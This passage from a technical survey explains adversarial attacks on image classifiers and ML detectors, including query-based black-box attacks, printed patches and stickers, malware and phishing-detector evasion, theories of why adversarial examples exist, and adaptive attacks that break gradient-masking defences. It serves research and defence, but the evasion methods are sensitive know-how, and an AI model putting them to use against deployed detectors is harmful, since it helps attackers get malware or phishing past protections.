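where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This is the method of finite differences. It takes two queries per pixel value, so one full gradient costs 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Twenty steps of PGD on the CIFAR-10 image would need 122,880.

The attack in *ZOO* (2017) used similar gradient estimates and came close to the results of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though it needed more iterations. It also beat substitute-based attacks, because it attacks the target directly and doesn't rely on adversarial examples transferring from another model. Later attacks needed fewer queries because they estimated the gradient along fewer directions, such as the principal components of the data.

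*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It is a random search that tries a change and keeps it only if the loss improves. It is fast because of the kind of change it tries. Successful ℓ∞ attacks usually move almost every pixel value by the full budget, so the search considers only images where each value is at x − ε or x + ε, except where that would leave the valid range. It begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, a pattern to which convolutional networks are particularly sensitive. At each step it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the whole square to either x − ε or x + ε.

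The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of a 224 × 224-pixel image, they are 50 pixels wide, and after eight halvings of the area they are 3 pixels wide. Each step uses one query, and the attack stops at the first success or after a set number of queries, 10,000 in the standard schedule. On ImageNet networks, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack.

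Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that Square Attack sometimes beats white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. This can happen because gradient attacks can fail when the gradients are uninformative, and random search doesn't use gradients. Their proof that random search converges covers only a variant of the method, so the evidence for using square-shaped changes is mostly experimental.

### Attacks that see only the label

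An attacker who sees only the predicted label usually learns nothing from a small change to the image, because the label stays the same. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks start with an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original image.

The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) finds adversarial examples by trial and error. It tries a random step that brings the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps the step only if the classifier's answer is still wrong. The final changes are about as small as those from gradient attacks. But every rejected step uses a query, and Chen and colleagues considered the total number of queries too high for real use.

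Their own attack, HopSkipJump, gets information from the rejections as well. It repeats three operations:

1. Search along the line between the current image and the original for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Query B nearby points, each a tiny random step u from the boundary. Multiply each step by +1 if the answer there is wrong and by −1 if it is right, then average the results.
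3. Move in the direction of that average, shortening the step until the answer is still wrong, and return to the first operation.

The average approximates the direction of the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the attacker probes in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the first two probes give wrong answers and the last two give right ones, the attacker reverses the last two and averages (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to get (0.5, 0.5). The attack then moves diagonally, deeper into the region of wrong answers. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction converges to that of the gradient as the probing steps shrink to zero, if the starting point lies on the boundary and the scores vary smoothly around it.

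In *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries on several defended MNIST models.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | labels | 6,400 in the trackpad experiment, then none for further examples |
| Finite differences | scores | 6,144 for each full gradient of a CIFAR-10 image |
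| Square Attack | scores | 1 per step, at most 10,000 in the standard schedule |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 1 per proposed step, including rejected ones |
| HopSkipJump | labels | B per round plus the searches: over 110 if B is 100 |

Rate limits stop only the attacks that need very many queries. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes, while estimating a single gradient by finite differences for a 224-pixel image takes almost three hours. A provider can also look for long runs of nearly identical images, which all of these attacks produce.

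Large platforms also have protections that were not designed for adversarial examples. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. The fourth examines the content, and the deep networks that researchers usually attack mostly work in this layer. The first layer is likely to block an attacker who sends thousands of test images. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may respond differently to the same input at different times. HopSkipJump, by contrast, assumes a prompt and consistent answer to every query.

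### Printed and physical attacks

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could set every pixel value exactly. An attacker who alters a real object has to rely on a printer and a camera, and small changes seldom survive both. Slides from a talk by Hammel show an altered image of a stop sign that a network classified as a 50 speed-limit sign with 99.9% confidence. In a smartphone photograph of the altered image, the network recognised the stop sign with 97.6% confidence. The alteration also failed on a picture of the sign in a different pose.

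Guo and colleagues list lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing among the conditions that a physical attack has to withstand. The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and co-workers introduced in 2017. The attacker no longer raises the loss for a single image, but its average over many simulated views:

maximise the average of L(t(x + δ), y) over random transformations t.

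Each transformation t might rotate the picture, resize it, change its brightness and add camera noise. At every step the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and changes the image in the direction of the mean gradient. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value in four views are 3, −3, 2 and −2. Raising the value would help in two views and hurt equally in the other two, so the mean is zero and the attack leaves the value unchanged. If the gradients are 1, 2, 1 and 2, the mean is 1.5 and the attack raises the value. The attack therefore favours changes that work from many viewpoints. These changes are usually larger than a digital attack would need, and a good average doesn't guarantee success in any particular view. Athalye and co-workers used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles.

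Physical attacks often restrict the change to certain areas but let it be as strong as necessary there. In 2016 Sharif and co-workers printed patterned eyeglass frames to defeat face recognition. Their optimisation could change only the pixels covered by the frames, and it used several photographs of the wearer so that the pattern would work in different poses. It also penalised colours that the printer couldn't reproduce, and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur. When a male researcher wore one pair of the frames, the system identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich.

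In 2018, Eykholt and co-workers did something similar by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. They optimised the pattern on photographs taken under varying conditions. Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Both teams knew the weights of the model they attacked. Eykholt and co-workers tested an image classifier rather than a complete driving system.

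The glasses and the stickers were designed for a particular face or sign, but the adversarial patch, which Tekeste and colleagues credit to Brown and co-workers, works on scenes the attacker has never seen. Brown and co-workers optimised a small round picture over many photographs, pasting it in at random positions, sizes and angles. When they laid the printed patch next to a banana, a network that had recognised the banana classified the image as a toaster. Because a single-label classifier outputs only one label, the patch doesn't have to hide the banana, but it does have to be more conspicuous to the network.

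Physical attacks look weaker when the target is a different model or part of a larger system. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, and note that its inventors found it worked much less well on other face recognition models. They argue that cropping the picture above the forehead would remove the patch, and that a strange sticker on a hat may draw more attention to the wearer.

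Complete systems can also fail in ways that an attack on the network alone would miss. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that shrinks an image before classification. The shrunken image shows something different from the original, so the network's label is correct for the shrunken image but wrong for the original. They also quote a study of attacks on real speech recognition systems, in which the researchers could not directly use any existing white-box gradient method, even with estimated gradients, and relied on knowledge of audio instead.

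### Inputs that must keep working

Programs are harder to alter than photographs because a changed program may no longer run. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) therefore uses Windows malware as a test case for practical attacks. A detector may convert a file into a list of features, and an attack may find a small change to that list that makes the file look harmless. The attacker can use this change only if some working program has the altered features. Attackers therefore prefer edits that do not change the program's behaviour, such as adding bytes that it never executes.

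This kind of edit worked against Cylance, an antivirus product. According to Raff and colleagues, the product contained a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms, and anyone could reverse-engineer the list because the product could be installed at home. Inserting text strings from the whitelisted material into malicious files made the detector classify those files as harmless. The method is a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters from the early 2000s.

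Bytes can't change by a fraction, so gradient attacks on files need an extra search. In the attack used in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attacker uses the gradient to choose candidate positions and values, then tests many candidates and keeps the best. Testing more candidates helps only up to a point, because the gradient already identifies the important positions.

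A 2021 contest shows how people attack models they can't see. Contestants had to modify ten phishing pages so that seven detectors each rated them below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pages still looked the same in a browser. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair had planned to train a substitute model but decided it would take too many queries. They relied on their knowledge of HTML instead and finished on the last of the 42 days. One person working alone took third place with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of its work. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the winning pair's attack took the least effort, although it was the most laborious of the four.

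### Do real attackers use these methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom use gradients because simpler methods work. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also examined a commercial phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages with known brands. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

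The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Some pages used more than one:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Phishers have used some of these techniques for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that phishers use gradients, and ended a 2023 talk on the subject with "We cannot prove it (yet)", since nobody can tell from a page how it was made.

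Another problem is that the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that crude methods are common and sometimes work, but it would probably have missed the most skilful attackers. Incident databases have a similar gap, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed.

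*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), both on network intrusion detection, cite Apruzzese and co-workers for the claim and add no new evidence. The 2026 paper does give reasons specific to the field: outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, and the features of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them one at a time.

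Raff and colleagues looked for documented malicious attacks on working systems and found few. They classify the Cylance case as a vulnerability that outsiders reported to the company, with no confirmed criminal use. Attackers often have an easier way to do the same harm. Criminals can hide malware from antivirus software with ready-made "packing" tools that scramble a file's contents, and someone able to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record.

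Raff and colleagues conclude from this that most companies should not pay for a robust model, and they support the advice with a small calculation. If a normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same formula the robust model is worth having even if it is about 48 percentage points less accurate than the normal one. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

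Researchers who defend worst-case tests reply that a system shouldn't depend on its attackers remaining ignorant or unskilled. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* adds that an attacker who never computes a gradient can still change a file at random, see how the model responds, and keep the best version. The paper treats this as largely the same attack with a less efficient search. If so, a white-box test is relevant even to a defender who expects only guesswork, because it quickly finds changes that a patient attacker could eventually find by guessing.

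Even Raff and colleagues recommend robust models after a break-in has exposed the model or its data, and when the product runs on customers' machines. Antivirus software is the clearest example, since an attacker can install a copy, take it apart and test new malware against it in private.

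## Why small changes alter the prediction

Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. Some attribute them to the way networks compute, and others to the training data or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Each explanation supports different defences.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can alter the prediction because a network's scores respond almost linearly to pixel values near any given image, and an attacker can change thousands of those values at once. As the earlier cat-and-dog example showed, the effects of these changes add up when their signs are chosen to push the score in the same direction. They mostly cancel when the signs are random, which would explain why random noise does so little. The success of FGSM also supports the argument, since that attack treats the loss as linear.

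*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) objects that linearity cannot explain why multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, because a single step would already be optimal on a linear classifier. But the ten-percentage-point gap between FGSM and PGD reported earlier came from a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, and ordinary networks often fail under a single step.

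A more serious problem is that linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes the task of telling white images from black ones, where white pixel values are close to 1 and black ones close to −1. A linear classifier can do this by adding up all 3,072 values. An attacker who lowers every value of a white image by 0.1 lowers the sum by about 307, but the sum starts near 3,072, so the classifier still labels the image white. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of values, so higher dimension gives the attacker no advantage. The classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per value.

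A linear classifier is fragile only if it relies on patterns in which the classes differ very little. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin argued that classifiers do rely on such patterns. In their account, the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data, along directions in which images hardly vary. The account does not explain why training would produce such a boundary.

### Useful but fragile features

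Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the fragile patterns help the network to classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

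average of min y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

Suppose cats and dogs differ in two measurements. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, their usefulness (average agreement with the correct label) is 0.71 and 0.89, so the second is more useful. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2, the first falls to 0.57, but the second falls to −0.89 and indicates the wrong class on average. For normally distributed data, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. The weights here are 1 and 40, so the classifier relies mainly on the second measurement. Ilyas and colleagues proved for this kind of case that adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the data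 varied more equally in all directions, which reduces the weight on the second measurement.

Their main experiment tests whether real images contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network outputs the target class, and relabel the image with that class.
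4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images alone.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The change had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, which comes to about 2 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value. To a person, nearly all the new training labels look wrong. Yet the new networks did far better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10:

| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a reduced ImageNet |
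|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| target by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy but the best evidence. A network that had learnt what people see in those images would call every test cat a dog and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy under this rule must therefore come from the adversarial changes.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images had good accuracy on clean images and considerable robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost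 no robustness. Both findings held when the new network had a different architecture, so the method did not simply copy the first network's weights. The results also weaken the case that linearity is a sufficient cause, since the same kind of network became robust or fragile depending on its training data.

Shared fragile features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images from one network. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learnt most from these images.

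### Replies to the feature experiments

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a possible flaw in the experiment with random targets. Pushing an image towards "cat" may also make its robust features very slightly more cat-like. Since random labels have no other link to the visible content, the new network could learn from that slight change. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce some accuracy, but the amount is small. Choosing targets by the fixed rule excludes this explanation because the robust features then point to the wrong class.

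The definition of a non-robust feature is easier to fault than the experiment. In another reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh builds a feature by adding a robust, useful signal to a fragile, useless one. Under the definition, the sum is useful and non-robust, although its useful part is robust. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by that standard. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition needs refining but point out that Goh's feature could not produce their results. An attack would flip only its useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helps on ordinary ones.

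Nakkiran's main reply was to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained ten additional networks and designed an attack that fools the target network while keeping the other ten correct. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, it succeeded on 98.6% of images, about as often as PGD. However, only 0.8% of its adversarial examples fooled a freshly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule:

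| Attack used to alter the training images | Correct label on test images | Label that the rule would give |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his attack, the new network learnt the visible content and almost nothing else. With PGD, the visible content had more influence than the adversarial changes under the ℓ∞ budget and slightly less under the ℓ2 budget. Engstrom and colleagues report that the fragile features had more influence in their version of the experiment, so the result seems to depend on how the experimenter makes the changes.

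Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise from overfitting. In his black-and-white task, he gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. When a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 per value changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training data. White and black images differ greatly in every pixel, so no fragile feature in the data can be responsible.

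Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that some do, and that repairing faults such as overfitting will not remove those. The experiments support this weaker claim well, but they do not measure what share of a network's vulnerability comes from useful features. Nakkiran's results strengthen one part of the theory, because the examples that didn't transfer to other networks were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

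### Features that share the same neurons

Fragile features may also come from the way a network stores information. In what is called superposition, a layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few of them occur together and their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the target, as if that feature were fully present. Small changes add up as in the linear explanation, but across the network's internal features instead of pixels.

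Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and varied how often each feature occurred. Networks trained on rarer features packed more of them into the same units and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In these small networks, changing either the packing or the vulnerability to attack therefore tended to change the other.

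In ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness, not superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, did better on more robust versions of the network. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But a network that has stopped using fragile features would have fewer features to store, so greater robustness could have reduced superposition rather than resulted from it.

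### Arguments from high dimension

Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples follow from the input's high dimension, regardless of what the network has learnt. For example, if data are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or 0.018. A classifier that is wrong only where the first coordinate exceeds 0.042 is right about 99% of the time, but half of all points lie within about 0.042 of an error. That distance is small compared with the typical distance between two random points, which is 1.41.

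The isoperimetric theorem for spheres implies that if errors cover 1% of the surface, at least half of all points lie within about 0.04 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only roughly doubles that distance, to 0.086.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and co-workers, 2018) argues along these lines for data that form a high-dimensional surface, and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and co-workers, 2018) does so for the space of all possible images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford and co-workers, 2019) starts from errors under random noise. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. If the boundary nearby is flat, it lies 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the image, although a typical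 noise vector has a length of 5.5. For that boundary to lie at a distance of 1, the network would have to misclassify only about one noisy copy in 10²³.

Gilmer, Shafahi and their co-workers assume that the data fill many dimensions fairly evenly. If a class's images occupy only a small part of the space, the guarantee of nearby errors weakens. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a 1% error rate guarantees errors only within a distance of about 0.5, which is no longer a small change. The argument from noise does not depend on this assumption, because the noise fills the whole space, but its figure of 0.23 does depend on the boundary being nearly flat.

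Human vision is hard to reconcile with any claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. People misclassify some pictures, and their eyes receive input of very high dimension, yet the changes that fool networks don't fool them. Either natural images don't satisfy the assumptions behind the claim, or people have adversarial examples that nobody has found. Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that such examples might exist but be hard to find, since an experimenter can't compute gradients through a particular person's brain. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), when people were asked which label a computer would give an adversarial image, they chose correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images tested. This doesn't show that people make the same mistakes themselves.

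A limit on robustness can also be computed from the data, without assuming that the data are evenly spread. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by at most 12 levels in every pixel value, an attacker with a budget of 8 can move both to the same halfway image, and every classifier must then get at least one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to turn such conflicts into a lower bound on the loss of any classifier, including under the cross-entropy loss. For a finite set of images, the bound can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem. It can rule out a certain level of robustness on those images, but a low bound doesn't mean that training will find a robust network.

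### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they measure the dimension of a set defined by the network. This set, which they call the perceptual manifold of a class, contains all possible inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stop when confidence passes 90%.

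They measure the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For variances of 4, 4, 0 and 0, this ratio is 64/32, or 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions. For 9, 1, 0 and 0, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. Equal variance in all 3,072 directions would give 3,072.

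An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy had a ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every image, including every picture of a dog, lies close to it.

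If they are right, more robust networks should have lower ratios, and this was clearly the case across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. The most robust networks averaged about 250, far above the 10 of natural images. Most samples looked like noise, but some from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these included a deer, a dog and a horse, with ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

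This is a correlation. Nobody had trained these networks to lower the ratio, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dimension from the other effects of adversarial training. The causal claim rests on a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

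The toy model has two limitations. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest change that the usual budget of 8 levels allows. The result also depends on the radius. By the same formula, a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions has a squared distance of about 468, so high dimension barely reduces the distance when the radius is small.

Fragility may also cause the high ratio, rather than result from it. The samples start as random noise, which varies about equally in every direction. If a network is fragile, a tiny change is enough to make it confident, so the samples remain almost pure noise and keep its high ratio. Data from Salvatore and colleagues fit this explanation, since samples from ordinary networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. For CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, a caption of random letters gave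 about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the distance measurement from natural images, with similar results, but that doesn't settle whether the ratio depends on the starting point.

### Robust networks still see differently from people

The remaining gap between 250 dimensions and 10 suggests that robust networks still differ from people in which images they classify as cats. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this by comparing the labels from four robust ImageNet classifiers with people's choices. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with labels such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

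The classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, but a single classifier could have done clearly better than the rest, and none did. Reznik and colleagues showed by simulation that a classifier with human-like judgement would have matched people on about 86% of its pictures.

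They also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is smaller but harder to attribute to the selection of pictures. Across the 17 classifiers, agreement with people was not significantly related to robust accuracy.

Reznik and colleagues cite other studies in which adversarial training did bring networks closer to human vision in some respects. Both findings can be true, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and the generated pictures could lie farther away.

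### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, useful features explain why training makes the network sensitive to those changes, and superposition may explain how the features interfere. This process may produce the large regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. They disagree with Ilyas and colleagues mainly in arguing that reliance on fragile features alone would not explain why a robust network's whole region shrinks. However, ignoring fragile features could itself lower the measured dimension, because a network that ignores them needs larger changes before it becomes confident.

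Overfitting can't be the whole cause, since a network trained on adversarially changed images can learn to classify ordinary ones. Human vision conflicts with the claim that every accurate classifier must be fragile, because people recognise objects accurately despite such small changes.

The explanations lead to different expectations about defences:

| Explanation | What should help | Expected difficulty |
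|---|---|---|
| Linearity | networks that respond less to many coordinated small changes | the same sums also carry useful signals |
| Non-robust features | data or training objectives that stop rewarding fragile features | lower clean accuracy if those features carry information that others lack |
| Overfitting | cleaner labels and shorter training | useful fragile features remain |
| Evenly spread, high-dimensional data | a far lower error rate | huge reductions in error buy little distance |
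| Superposition | networks that pack fewer features into each layer | less capacity for the same size |
| High-dimensional class regions | training that shrinks those regions | even the most robust networks tested are far from the dimension of natural images |

The last prediction would be the easiest to test causally. Researchers could lower the participation ratio directly, without adversarial training. If robust accuracy did not rise, high dimension would seem to be a symptom of fragility rather than a cause.

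## Gradient masking and attacks designed for a specific defence

Most proposed defences against adversarial examples have failed, usually because they stopped the attack used to test them without removing the adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and names gradient masking as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker while small changes to the image can still alter the prediction. PGD then finds few adversarial examples, and the network looks robust until someone tries an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence.

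### Three forms of masking and their remedies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking and an attack technique that overcomes each.

In the first form, the gradient doesn't exist or is wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A value of 120 becomes 128, and so do 119 and 121, so the derivative is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The remedy is to run the real defence on the forward pass, but to replace the broken step with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. If the step g leaves the image almost unchanged, as rounding does, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

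∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x).

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When they used the stand-in in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

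In the second form, the defence makes random choices at each prediction, so a gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in attacks that use physical objects seen from many angles.

The third form occurs when a defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying the image. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid this problem by reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over z. The attacker can then compute the gradient without going through the loop.

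Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Form of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | broken | 0% |
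| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | broken, in some cases also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects adversarial examples by their distances to neighbours | broken | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units in each layer | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | vanishing | 9% |
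| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the closest output of an image generator | vanishing | 55% |

The accuracies come from different datasets and budgets, so they don't rank the defences. The third method was never meant as a defence, according to its inventors. Reparameterisation did less in practice than the scheme suggests. It found adversarial examples among the outputs of Defense-GAN's generator, but the actual defence doesn't preserve such images exactly. The successful attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used BPDA, and the one on Defense-GAN worked 45% of the time.

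Defenders can overestimate how hard a defence is to attack, as happened with random resizing. This defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its inventors thought it "computationally impossible" for an attack to cover many more of these combinations than they had tried. But the attacker needs only a sample of combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues used such an attack to reduce accuracy to zero, from 32.8% in the original paper, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

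Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its inventors had to design their own attack for this format, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on the resulting adversarial examples. They reported 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8 pixel levels. BPDA, which replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope, reduced this to 30%, because the network had learnt to resist only a weak attack. The same kind of training without the encoding gave about 50%.

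The two papers that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the defended models' accuracy below what the papers claimed.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of gradient masking. Papernot and co-workers adapted it from a method for transferring what a large network has learnt to a smaller one. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

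p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The training has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Use it to give each training image a set of probabilities, such as 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 each for "dog" and "frog", in place of a single label.
3. Train a second network on these soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network to use.

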